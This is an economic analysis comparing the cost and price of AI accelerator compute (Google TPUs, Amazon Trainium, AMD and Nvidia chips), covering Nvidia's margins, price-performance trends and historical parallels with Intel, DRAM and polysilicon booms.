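A cheap chip saves less if it does less work. Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood, the B200 and the B300 on the language model Qwen3.5, using the same number format. The next table gives the cost to a company that buys the chips. The first row is calculated from Ibarra and colleagues' throughput figures and the hourly costs above.

| Cost per million tokens | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
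|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second for each user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood is cheapest in all three rows, but its advantage over the B200 ranges from 34% down to 8%. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 is slightly cheaper. In Ironwood's best result, users also wait longer for the first token, an average of 5.4 seconds compared with 3.8 seconds on a B200.

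The test also leaves out two of Nvidia's strengths. Nvidia's GPUs can calculate with four-bit numbers, which is faster but slightly reduces answer quality, and Ironwood has no hardware for this. Nvidia's racks can also use some GPUs to process prompts and others to generate answers, a method that Google uses internally but had not yet fully optimised for customers. With this method, a GB300 rack did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ibarra and colleagues priced the TPU at Google's own cost.

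For training, the comparison depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's advertised speed that it achieves on useful work. Patel and colleagues assume 30% for a GB300. They calculate that to match the GB300's cost per useful calculation, a TPU needs 15% utilisation at Google's own cost, or 19% at Anthropic's rental price.

They think Anthropic can reach 40% utilisation, which would make its training 52% cheaper than on a GB300. Much of this saving depends on Anthropic using its TPUs better than other companies use their GPUs. If both chips ran at 30%, the saving would be 37%. There is some reason to expect higher utilisation on TPUs, since Nvidia advertises speeds that its chips can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximise speed, Blackwell reached only 70% to 80% of its advertised figure. But Anthropic, unlike most buyers, also has former Google engineers who know the TPU well.

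Trainium depends even more on skilled programmers. Amazon says Trainium3 reaches 43% utilisation with standard software and about 60% with hand-written code on one family of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. At the same hourly cost, the hand-written code makes each useful calculation 28% cheaper. A customer with a small training budget might spend more on programmers than it saves on computing.

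Analysts still rate Trainium's overall performance below its competitors'. Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) quotes one from the investment bank Jefferies who said so when Amazon launched the chip. But SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* found that Trainium2 offered more memory bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia's systems, which suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers).

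### How many chips pay for a design?

A custom chip pays for itself when the total saving on all units covers the fixed cost of designing it and writing its software:

chips needed = fixed cost / saving per chip

saving per chip = hours of use × (v × hourly cost of Nvidia's GPU − hourly cost of the custom chip)

Here v is how much work the custom chip does compared with Nvidia's. Google does not publish its design costs, so the next table assumes $3 billion for one generation, including software. Broadcom spends about that much each quarter on research for all its products. The table also assumes that the chips run continuously for four years, or 35,040 hours, and that the $1.03 excludes design costs.

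| Case | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as a B200 | $24,500 | 122,000 |
| 75% of a B200's output | $9,400 | 320,000 |
| Same output, but Nvidia's system costs 30% less | $6,300 | 473,000 |
| 90% of the output, and Nvidia's system costs 30% less | $2,100 | 1.4 million |

Google makes enough TPUs to break even in every case. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* gives forecasts of about 4 million units in 2026 and 7 million in 2028. Even if the design cost $10 billion, Google would need only 1.1 million chips to break even in the second case. A company that wanted 50,000 chips would save at most $1.2 billion, so it would lose money on a $3 billion design. It would do better to rent TPUs or buy from Nvidia.

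The last two cases matter because Nvidia can respond to competition. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved around 30% on its Nvidia systems before using any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them. They say Nvidia prefers to invest in such customers rather than cut its prices, because price cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm investors. If so, Nvidia's reported margin overstates what it keeps from its most important customers. Unlike a discount, though, an investment gives Nvidia shares that may become valuable.

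Google may therefore benefit from its TPUs even when it buys GPUs. But if Nvidia offered Google the same terms, each TPU would save much less than the current price difference suggests.

### Why AMD hasn't taken more of the market

AMD sells accelerators to anyone, so its customers can avoid Nvidia's prices without paying to design their own chips. AMD's company-wide gross margin was about 50% in 2025, compared with roughly 75% for Nvidia. AMD's figure includes PC processors and gaming chips, so its margin on accelerators may differ.

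Since buyers also pay for servers, power and buildings, a slower chip has to be much cheaper to compete. If an Nvidia GPU costs $35,000 and each accelerator needs $30,000 of other spending, an AMD chip that does 80% as much work has to sell for $22,000 or less to offer equally good value. If it does 60% as much, the limit is $9,000. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as Nvidia's B300, which costs about $8,500 to build. If the MI355X costs about the same, a $9,000 price would leave AMD almost nothing for research.

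On the long tasks where SemiAnalysis found AMD's MI355X 138% more expensive than the B200, the MI355X's total cost would have to fall by 58% to match. Accelerator chips made up an average of 44% of hardware and energy costs in the older training systems that Cottier and colleagues studied. If chips make up a similar share of the MI355X's total cost, the B200 would still be cheaper for these tasks even if AMD gave its chips away.

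Better software could help AMD more than lower prices. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's MI300 chips reached 50% to 70% of their advertised speed in favourable tests, a smaller share than Nvidia's chips reached. AMD's software was also missing more than 600 of the automated tests that developers use to catch errors in PyTorch, the standard programming framework for AI. Developers of the main open-source programs for running models focus on Nvidia when a new model comes out, so customers who choose AMD may have to wait for good support or do some of the work themselves.

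AMD has also been slow to build large systems. It planned to release its first rack comparable to Nvidia's at the end of 2026, about a year after Amazon launched Trainium3. Nvidia has also invested in some smaller cloud companies, which gives them another reason to avoid AMD and Google.

AMD has offered large customers incentives beyond low prices. OpenAI can receive up to 10% of AMD's shares as part of its agreement to buy AMD's accelerators, which Patel and colleagues call an "equity rebate". This reduces OpenAI's effective cost at the expense of AMD's existing shareholders. AMD could not afford to offer every customer the same deal.

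### Custom chips still need scarce parts

Google's saving does not by itself increase the world's supply of accelerators. Epoch AI points out that TPUs and Trainiums need the same kinds of TSMC wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Google's Ironwood TPU uses as much HBM as Nvidia's B200, so when memory is the bottleneck, making one more Ironwood can mean making one fewer B200.

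Packaging capacity is growing, but more slowly than demand for custom chips. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 a year later, an increase of about 43% at the midpoints. Broadcom's shipments of custom accelerators rose 3.5-fold in the year to August 2026. Unless new designs use much less packaging per chip, shipments of custom accelerators can't keep growing at this rate without taking capacity from other companies.

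Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double to about $115 billion in fiscal 2027, and says customers want even more chips. CEO Hock Tan lists leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates (the base layers of chip packages) among the supplies that limit the forecast. Broadcom is opening its own substrate factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027, which should ease the substrate shortage.

Buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that electricity was Google's main bottleneck, partly because it could take up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-centre company. In September 2026, Tan said Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers could install them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

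## Has the cost of compute fallen faster than its price?

The cost of compute probably fell faster than its price around 2023, but since then the price has probably fallen faster. Nvidia's margins rose when the H100 replaced the A100, so Nvidia passed only part of the fall in cost on to buyers. With Blackwell, the price of a unit of computing fell by about half, while its manufacturing cost fell by perhaps 15% to 25%.

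### Correcting a price trend

If a seller's gross margin is m, then

cost per unit of performance = price per unit of performance × (1 − m)

Researchers usually report price-performance as growth in performance per dollar. If this grows by a fraction g each year, while the margin moves from m₀ to m₁ over T years, then performance per dollar of manufacturing cost grows each year by a factor of

(1 + g) × ((1 − m₀) / (1 − m₁))^(1/T)

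If the margin is constant, the cost and price of compute fall at the same rate. Cost falls faster than price if the margin rises, and more slowly if it shrinks.

Removing a constant 90% margin would make compute ten times cheaper once, without changing the rate of progress before or after.

When the margin rises from 57% to 75%, cost falls from 43% to 25% of the price. Cost is therefore 0.25 / 0.43 = 0.58 times what the price trend implies, a 1.72-fold reduction. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, this reduction equals about 16 months of progress. It is a one-time change, and a second reduction of the same size would require the margin to rise to 85.5%.

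### How quickly has the price fallen?

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It divides the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what their first owners paid, in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the same rate in November 2026, but the sales data end before Rubin and before most of the increase in HBM prices.

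Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. It was 23% higher for chips bought in 2024 than for those bought in 2023, and rose another 91% for chips bought in 2025.

The average also depends on who buys the chips. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes a TPU v6e look almost six times as good per dollar as an H100. If Google's share of spending rises, average price-performance improves even if no prices change. For Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300), Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that price-performance grew 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

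Older estimates are mostly lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years (32% a year), or every 2.07 years (40% a year) for GPUs common in machine-learning research. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. This implies that performance per dollar grew 32% a year for whole systems. The recent 49% may be a real acceleration, but its confidence interval includes the older 40%.

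### Nvidia's gross margin since 2015

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is mostly calendar 2024. Its gross margin was 55.5% in fiscal 2015, according to NVIDIA's *2015 Annual Review* (2015), and 56.5% in the last quarter of fiscal 2016 (NVIDIA, 2016). It climbed to about 65% by fiscal 2022. Then demand for gaming cards collapsed, Nvidia wrote down unsold stock, and the margin fell to 56.9% in fiscal 2023. It recovered quickly (NVIDIA, 2024; NVIDIA, 2026).

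| Period | Gross margin | Production cost per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2015 | 55.5% | $44.50 |
| Fiscal 2022 | about 65% | $35 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 56.9% | $43.10 |
| Last quarter of fiscal 2023 | 63.3% | $36.70 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 72.7% | $27.30 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 75.0% | $25.00 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 71.1% | $28.90 |
| Last quarter of fiscal 2026 | 75.0% | $25.00 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | $25.20 |

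To correct a price trend between two of these periods, divide the later cost figure by the earlier one. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| From | To | Cost relative to what the price trend implies | Yearly growth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2015 | October 2026 quarter | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Fiscal 2022 | October 2026 quarter | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Fiscal 2023 | October 2026 quarter | 0.58 | 1.14 |
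| Last quarter of fiscal 2023 | Last quarter of fiscal 2026 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2026 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The 57% in the earlier example is therefore an unusually low starting point. Starting from fiscal 2022 instead gives a correction factor of 1.4.

The fourth row covers nearly the same period as Epoch AI's data. If Nvidia's company-wide margin also applied to its accelerators, performance per dollar of manufacturing cost would have grown 66% a year, compared with 46% per dollar of price.

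Starting a year later removes this difference. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar of price grew by an average of 53% a year. Correcting for the change in margin between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026 reduces this to 49%, but the reduction comes from the $4.5 billion H20 charge, without which the correction is close to zero.

Almost all of the increase came in one year. The quarterly margin rose from 63.3% in January 2023 to 76.0% in January 2024 and has not been much higher since.

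### Did Nvidia earn more on each accelerator?

The correction requires the margin on accelerators, but Nvidia reports one for the whole company, which can rise just because accelerators make up more of its sales. Data-centre products made up about 60% of revenue in the January 2023 quarter and 93% in the October 2026 quarter.

Nvidia's accounts are consistent with no change in its data-centre margin. If the company had always earned a margin of 77.3% on data-centre products and 42.5% on everything else, the change in product mix alone would have raised its overall margin from 63.3% to 74.8%, which is the entire increase. Both assumed margins are plausible.

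Nvidia's move from boards to lower-margin racks works in the other direction and could hide a rise in the margin on the GPU itself.

Chip prices are better evidence that the margin rose with the H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023. But the H100 has about 3.2 times the A100's peak 16-bit performance, so it must have sold for about 2.5 times as much. Nvidia's margin rose unless the H100 cost at least 2.5 times as much to make. That is unlikely, since both chips have one large compute die and came with 80 GB of memory. The size of the increase is unclear without a good estimate of the A100's manufacturing cost.

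### From the H100 to the B200

A Raymond James analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000–$40,000* estimated the cost of both the H100 and the B200, so the two can be compared directly. Using one analyst's figures reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in method for a change in cost.

The next table prices the H100 at $30,000, Epoch AI's figure for 2023, and the B200 at $35,000, the middle of Huang's range. Peak 16-bit performance is 989 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 2,250 trillion for the B200. These "dense" figures exclude the extra speed the chips can reach by skipping zeros. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 for the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

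| | H100 | B200 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $3,100 | $6,000 | +94% |
| Sale price | $30,000 | $35,000 | +17% |
| Cost per trillion 16-bit operations per second | $3.13 | $2.67 | −15% |
| Price per trillion 16-bit operations per second | $30.33 | $15.56 | −49% |
| Cost per terabyte per second of bandwidth | $925 | $750 | −19% |
| Price per terabyte per second of bandwidth | $8,960 | $4,380 | −51% |
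| Chip-level gross margin | 90% | 83% | −7 points |

The price of compute fell much faster than its cost on both performance measures. The choice of measure cannot change this result, because price and cost are divided by the same number. Price fell faster because the B200 costs 94% more to make than the H100 but sells for only 17% more. The two would have fallen at the same rate if the B200 sold for about $58,000.

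Manufacturing cost fell so little because the B200 gets most of its extra performance from extra silicon. Each of its two dies does only about 14% more 16-bit work than the H100's single die, and TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same 5 nm process. The B200 also has 2.4 times as much memory, of a more expensive type, and its packaging fails more often.

Nvidia's gross profit per chip rose only 8%, from $26,900 to $29,000, while performance more than doubled. Nvidia passed most of the improvement on to buyers, even though it had plenty of pricing power.

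The inputs are uncertain, but reasonable alternatives give the same answer. The H100 may have cost as little as $2,540, which is Epoch AI's H200 estimate minus the extra memory, or as much as $3,320, the older Raymond James figure. Epoch AI's range for the B200 is $5,700 to $7,300. At the extremes of these estimates, the cost per unit of 16-bit performance could have fallen by 25% or risen by 26%. TechRadar's *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000* reports analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 for the H100 when demand peaked. At $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, the price per unit of performance fell by 30% to 67%, so even the smallest fall in price is larger than the largest fall in cost.

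The gap is smaller if both chips are priced in the same year. Epoch AI uses $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, which makes the fall in price 41% instead of 49%. System prices narrow the gap further. In Patel and Nishball's figures for August 2025, a GB200 rack sold for 81% more per GPU than an H100 server, not far below the 94% difference in manufacturing cost. This is partly because the rack includes more equipment per GPU. But the smaller gap also suggests that some of the fall in price came from H100s getting cheaper before buyers switched to Blackwell.

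### The whole market from 2024 to 2025

Epoch AI's sales and component data allow a similar comparison for the wider market, beyond the H100 and B200. Its quarterly figures add up to chip sales of about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts spending on components in those years at $22.0 billion and $52.1 billion, respectively. Component spending therefore rose from 18% of chip sales to 27%.

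Over the same period, the price of a unit of performance fell by 48%. Multiplying the remaining 52% by the increase in the component share gives

0.523 × (26.6 / 18.3) = 0.76

Component cost per unit of performance therefore fell by about 24%, half as much as price.

The components and chips in this calculation do not match perfectly. The sales include those of Chinese designers whose components are not in the cost data, and the component spending includes chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory grew by $11.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and by $4.8 billion the year before. But subtracting three-quarters of each increase (roughly the GPU share that Epoch AI assumes) from component spending barely changes the result, because spending falls by a similar proportion in both years.

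Both comparisons use Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices, so they are not independent. But the market-wide comparison does not rely on Raymond James's cost figures, and it also shows that price fell faster than cost when Blackwell replaced Hopper.

### What counts as performance?

Price-performance trends can depend heavily on number format. Chips do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits, and AI developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then partly to 8-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) uses 32-bit performance throughout, so it misses most of this gain. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite research which found that lower precision improved price-performance by up to a factor of ten. The move to lower precision may help explain why AI Impacts' *2019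 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found that the price of 16-bit computing was falling by 46% a year, equivalent to 85% annual growth in performance per dollar.

Epoch AI's recent series accounts for numerical precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. The B200 gets the same score for 9,000 trillion four-bit operations per second as for 2,250 trillion 16-bit ones, so the score understates the gain for a developer who can use four-bit numbers. At each chip's lowest precision, the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast as the H100, and its manufacturing cost per operation is 57% lower. Its price per operation is 74% lower, so price still fell faster than cost.

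The adjustment works less well for the B300. Nvidia raised the chip's four-bit speed to 13,500 trillion operations per second but left its 16-bit speed about the same as the B200's. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 accounts for over half of all spending and offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. That advantage seems to come entirely from four-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit work, the GB300 probably offers about 10% less performance per dollar.

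Counting only arithmetic can also make an improvement in memory look like a cost increase. A B300 costs about $8,500 to build, or $3.78 per trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with $3.13 for the H100, so by this measure manufacturing has become more expensive since 2023. But the B300 has 288 GB of memory, and its total cost per gigabyte is $30, compared with $39 for the H100. Large language models often need the memory more than the extra arithmetic.

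### Discounts and suppliers' profits

Epoch AI uses one representative price for most chips and keeps it constant while the chip is on sale. The GB200's performance per dollar rises from 1.72 to 1.76 times the H100's 2025 level over a year only because of the adjustment for inflation. Actual prices change more than this. AI Impacts noted in 2019 that GPU prices often fall after launch, and in a shortage buyers may pay more than the launch price. If large customers received bigger discounts on Blackwell than on Hopper, the price of compute fell faster than these figures show.

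Manufacturing cost can fall more slowly than resource cost if suppliers' profits grow, but this is unlikely to reverse the result for the H100 and B200. At 2025 prices, the B200's resource cost was roughly $2,710, or $1.20 per trillion 16-bit operations per second. If resource cost per operation had fallen by 49%, as the price did, the H100's resource cost would have been about $2,320. Its suppliers would then have kept only 25% of the $3,100 that Nvidia paid. TSMC's gross margin is far higher than that, and most of the money that didn't go to TSMC went to memory makers.

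Suppliers' profits matter more in 2026. Raising the price of HBM from $15 to $20 per gigabyte adds 19% to the manufacturing cost of a B200 without changing its resource cost. If Nvidia's gross margin falls by January 2027, as the company forecasts, price data will overstate the fall in Nvidia's own costs, even if chips take no more labour, materials or machinery to make.

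## What happened to cost and price in earlier chip and solar booms?

In earlier booms, Intel's high margins shrank gradually over several years while it still dominated its market, but makers of memory chips and solar-grade silicon lost theirs much faster once new factories opened. Nvidia's position is closer to Intel's, while its memory suppliers look more like the earlier memory and solar-silicon makers.

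### The experience curve

In 1966 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysed the costs of a large semiconductor manufacturer and concluded that a company's cost per unit falls by a predictable percentage each time its accumulated output doubles. BCG puts the typical fall at 20% to 30% after inflation. It called this the experience curve to distinguish it from the older learning curve, which covered only labour. *The Experience Curve*, by BCG's founder Henderson, explains that labour hours on repetitive work such as wartime aircraft production fell by about 10% to 15% per doubling.

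In BCG's account, a market leader can hold its price steady while its cost falls. The growing margin attracts rivals, who can make a profit even though their costs are higher. As they gain experience, one of them cuts its price to win customers, and the market price then falls faster than cost until margins return to normal.

Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $80, and cost falls by 25% per doubling. After three doublings, the cost is about $34. If the price is still $100, the gross margin has grown from 20% to 66%. Returning to a 20% margin would cut the price to $42, a 58% drop, even if the cost stopped falling.

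The published evidence for this pattern is mixed. *The Experience Curve* shows it for gas ranges and the plastic PVC, whose prices declined slowly for years and then fell steeply. But the prices of crushed limestone and integrated circuits moved in parallel with costs, so BCG's own chip example does not show a leader holding up its price. The charts also plot industry prices, from sources such as the US Bureau of Mines and an electronics trade association, so a flat price means a widening margin only if other evidence shows that cost was falling.

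### Intel in the 1990s

Intel dominated the market for microprocessors, the main chips in personal computers, and researchers have estimates of both its prices and its costs. Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, used quarterly data from the research firm MicroDesign Resources on each Intel processor sold between 1993 and 1999. Her price index follows each chip from one quarter to the next, and she split its changes into three parts:

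change in price index = change in cost per chip + change in markup − improvement in quality

| Average change per quarter | 1993–95 | 1996–99 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price index | −17.1% | −29.3% | −24.4% |
| Contribution of cost per chip | +5.5 | +2.5 | +3.7 |
| Contribution of markup | −5.8 | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Contribution of better quality | −16.8 | −26.0 | −22.3 |

Shrinking markups account for about 6 percentage points of the 24-point fall in prices, and better chips account for most of the rest. Markups fell equally fast before and after 1995, so they cannot explain why prices then began to fall faster. Cost per chip rose because each new family of processors was more expensive to make at first.

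An earlier version of the study, *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2002), attributed only 3.6 points to markups. It gave every chip equal weight when averaging markups, instead of weighting chips by sales. Intel's total revenue and manufacturing cost imply that the markup fell about 3.5% a quarter, which fits the lower figure better. The share due to markups was therefore between 15% and 24%.

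The price of an individual Intel chip fell steeply over its life, unlike Intel's average price. One Pentium sold for $1,000 at its launch in early 1994 and $800 by the end of that year, when it cost about $53 to make. Intel's processors typically sold for less than $100 by the time they left the market. Manufacturing cost changed little once production had settled down, so almost all of the fall in price reduced Intel's margin. Intel then launched a better chip at the old high price. Aizcorbe measures quality by how much more buyers pay for new chips than for old ones, so her quality figure depends partly on Intel's pricing.

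Intel's overall margin on its processors, before research and design costs, fell from 88% in 1993 to 73% in 1999. Its gross profit still tripled, from $6 billion to $18 billion. Total manufacturing costs rose more than eightfold, far more than the cost per chip, so Intel must have made many more chips. Aizcorbe links the declines in margin to competition, weak demand for PCs around 1995 and the Asian recession of 1998.

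It is hard to separate the effect of competition from that of technology. In Aizcorbe (2005), in *Moore’s Law, Competition and Intel’s Productivity in the Mid-1990s*, the price of a chip that has been on sale for a periods is

price = launch price × e^(−sa)

where s is how fast the price falls with age. A larger s makes the price index fall faster. Two things can raise it: faster technical progress, which makes Intel's next chip a better alternative, or a better chip from its rival AMD. Both would also lead Intel to launch new chips more often, as it did in the mid-1990s. The model therefore fits either explanation and does not say how much each one contributed.

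### When prices misstated technical progress

Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, covered a longer period and added the memory maker Micron. They calculated each company's ratio of price to average cost (including research and administration) from its operating income minus the value of employee stock options. They then divided each company's total cost by the number of transistors (the switches on a chip) it sold.

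| Average change per year | Quality-adjusted price | Price-to-cost ratio | Cost per transistor | Other quality changes and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1988–94 | −30.0% | +2.8% | −32.1% | +0.2 |
| Intel, 1994–2001 | −63.1% | −5.3% | −34.7% | −25.0 |
| Intel, 2001–04 | −40.5% | +11.2% | −25.5% | −23.4 |
| Micron, 1990–95 | −14.9% | +14.5% | −24.6% | −1.2 |
| Micron, 1995–2001 | −53.6% | −14.7% | −45.0% | −0.5 |
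| Micron, 2001–04 | −11.1% | +10.9% | −24.8% | +5.5 |

The table shows market-wide prices for each company's type of chip. The last column is in percentage points. The rows do not add up exactly because changes in the ratio and in cost multiply.

After 2001, microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year, compared with 63% before. Aizcorbe and colleagues conclude that technical progress did not slow, and that prices fell more slowly because margins recovered and scale and product mix changed. Intel's production costs for its most advanced chips, which the company shared with them, fell by a steady 35% or so per transistor each year from 1995 to 2005. New generations of manufacturing technology also kept arriving about every two years.

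How much margins contributed is uncertain because 2001 was an unusually bad year for Intel. If the later period starts in 2000 instead of 2001, the effect of the change in markup shrinks from 16.5 percentage points to 5. Either way, someone who used prices to measure technological progress would have seen a three-year slowdown that probably did not happen.

### Did Intel's prices stop falling?

A bigger disagreement is about the years around 2010, when the official US index showed microprocessor prices barely falling. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017) that the index was wrong because Intel had changed how it set list prices. Within a year of launch, Intel had cut the price of every desktop processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001, but of only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012.

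The official index compares each model's price with the same model's earlier price. Suppose Intel launches a chip for $300, then one twice as fast for $300, and never changes either price. The index shows no change, although the price of computing has halved.

Byrne and colleagues instead compared different models with a regression, using list prices and scores on standard performance tests for 177 Intel desktop processors:

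ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 if the price is from the second year) + error

Intel chip prices fell by an estimated 42% a year from 2009 to 2013 for the same performance, while the official index fell by 6% a year. The estimate comes from a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years. It uses only the first four quarters of prices for each chip, because Intel may have given large customers hidden discounts on older models.

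A simpler calculation also suggests a large fall in price. According to Byrne and colleagues, the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these rates imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year.

Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, disputed an earlier version of the study. His index, which adjusts Intel's list prices for technical features such as clock speed and memory, fell by only about 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He also used 1,580 monthly retail prices for 163 processors to test whether Intel had begun to give larger hidden discounts on older chips after 2006. If it had, those chips' retail prices should have fallen further below list price, but the relationship between retail and list prices did not change.

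The retail test is useful but does not settle the question. Its prices end in January 2011, before most of the period of greatest disagreement between the two sides. Shops may not get the same discounts as large PC makers. Even without hidden discounts, the official index could be wrong if buyers stopped buying old chips at their unchanged prices.

Flamm's cost data make it less likely that prices fell very slowly. He measured the costs plotted in two charts that Intel showed to investors. In the 2012 chart, cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year in the mid-2000s and 18% a year from late 2007 to 2012. The 2015 chart shows slower declines for the same years, then a faster decline of 19% a year up to 2014. Flamm thinks Intel had changed its definition of transistor density. The charts differ on whether the decline was slowing, but both show costs falling by at least 13% a year after 2007.

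If cost had fallen by 15% a year and price by only 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, a 60% gross margin would have grown to about 75%. Intel's reported gross margin stayed at roughly 60% to 65%, although Flamm notes that Intel started a campaign to raise its margins around 2010, when AMD was weak. Some of the saving may have gone into extra transistors that did little for performance. Still, the official index probably missed most of the fall in price, even if 42% a year is too high.

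Epoch AI's accelerator figures compare price and performance across generations, so they avoid the official index's main problem, but hidden discounts could still distort them.

### A boom and bust in memory

DRAM is the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers also stack to make HBM. Its price rose by 3% in 1993, 8% in 1994 and 1% in 1995, according to Aizcorbe's index. Over the first half of the 1990s, Micron's cost per transistor fell by about 25% a year, and its price-to-cost ratio nearly doubled. DRAM makers responded by building a lot of new capacity.

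DRAM prices began to fall rapidly in late 1995. They dropped by 47% in 1996, 59% in 1997 and 62% in 1998, a total of 92% in three years. Worldwide DRAM sales fell from roughly $41 billion in 1995 to $14 billion in 1998, but at the lower prices, the $14 billion bought about four times as much memory as the $41 billion had.

After some producers merged and demand for computers recovered, prices held nearly steady until late 2000, according to Aizcorbe and colleagues. Another downturn followed, and by 2001 Micron's price-to-cost ratio was about 61% below its 1995 level. The company was selling memory for less than its average cost.

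Even in this bust, most of the fall in price came from lower costs. Micron's price per transistor in 2001 was about 1.1% of its 1995 level. If its margin had stayed the same, the price would still have fallen to 2.8% of that level.

Busts also remove competitors. A flood of Japanese DRAM in 1985 and 1986 drove Intel and most other US companies out of the business. Flamm reports that three companies had 80% to 90% of DRAM sales by 2011. South Korea's export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. Flamm sees this as evidence of slower technical progress, but reduced competition may also have helped keep prices up.

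### The polysilicon shortage

Most solar panels contain polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chip makers also use. Subsidies in Germany and later Spain increased demand for panels from about 2004, but a new polysilicon plant took two or three years to build. The spot price rose from around $30 per kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Prices varied a lot between buyers, so these figures and the ones below are approximate.

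Solar panel prices stayed at about $3.50 to $4 per watt from 2004 to 2008, even though manufacturers were learning to use less silicon. At 8 grams of silicon per watt, a company that paid $400 per kilogram spent $3.20 per watt on silicon alone. A company with a contract at $80 per kilogram spent $0.64, so it could make a large profit at the same panel price.

First Solar benefited even more because its panels contain no polysilicon. By the end of 2008 it could make them for less than $1 per watt, and its gross margin that year was a little over 50%. The polysilicon shortage kept competitors' prices high, which let First Solar charge more for its own panels. This is close to BCG's account, except that a shortage rather than a market leader kept prices high.

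The polysilicon shortage lasted about four years. It ended when new plants opened just as the financial crisis and a cap on Spanish subsidies reduced demand. Polysilicon fell to around $55 per kilogram by the end of 2009 and below $20 by the end of 2012. Panel makers had also built too many factories, and panel prices fell to about $0.80 per watt in 2012, around 80% below their 2008 level.

Annual solar installations worldwide rose from 6–7 gigawatts in 2008 to about 30 gigawatts in 2012. Panel prices fell so much that buyers in 2012 got more than four times as much capacity as in 2008 for roughly the same total spending on panels. Many manufacturers did badly. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013.

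### Which of these cases resembles accelerators?

Nvidia's margins look a lot like Intel's in the mid-1990s. Intel's margin on its processors fell from 88% to 82% between 1993 and 1995, and Nvidia's chip-level margin fell from about 90% on the H100 to 83% on the B200. Both companies still earned more gross profit because they sold many more chips. Intel's margin fell 15 percentage points in six years, but the company kept control of its market. If Nvidia's chip-level margin fell by the same amount from 83%, its price would drop by 47% at the same manufacturing cost.

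PC makers could switch from Intel to AMD much more easily than Nvidia's customers can switch to a competitor, because AMD's processors ran the same software as Intel's. But PC makers did not design their own processors, while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Intel could also expand its own factories, while Nvidia depends on its suppliers.

The memory makers' current profits are more likely to collapse. Micron's recent operating margin of 81% means its prices are about 5.3 times its costs. Between 1984 and 2004, its price-to-cost ratio never rose above about 2. At today's costs, its prices would have to fall by 76% to bring its operating margin back to 20%.

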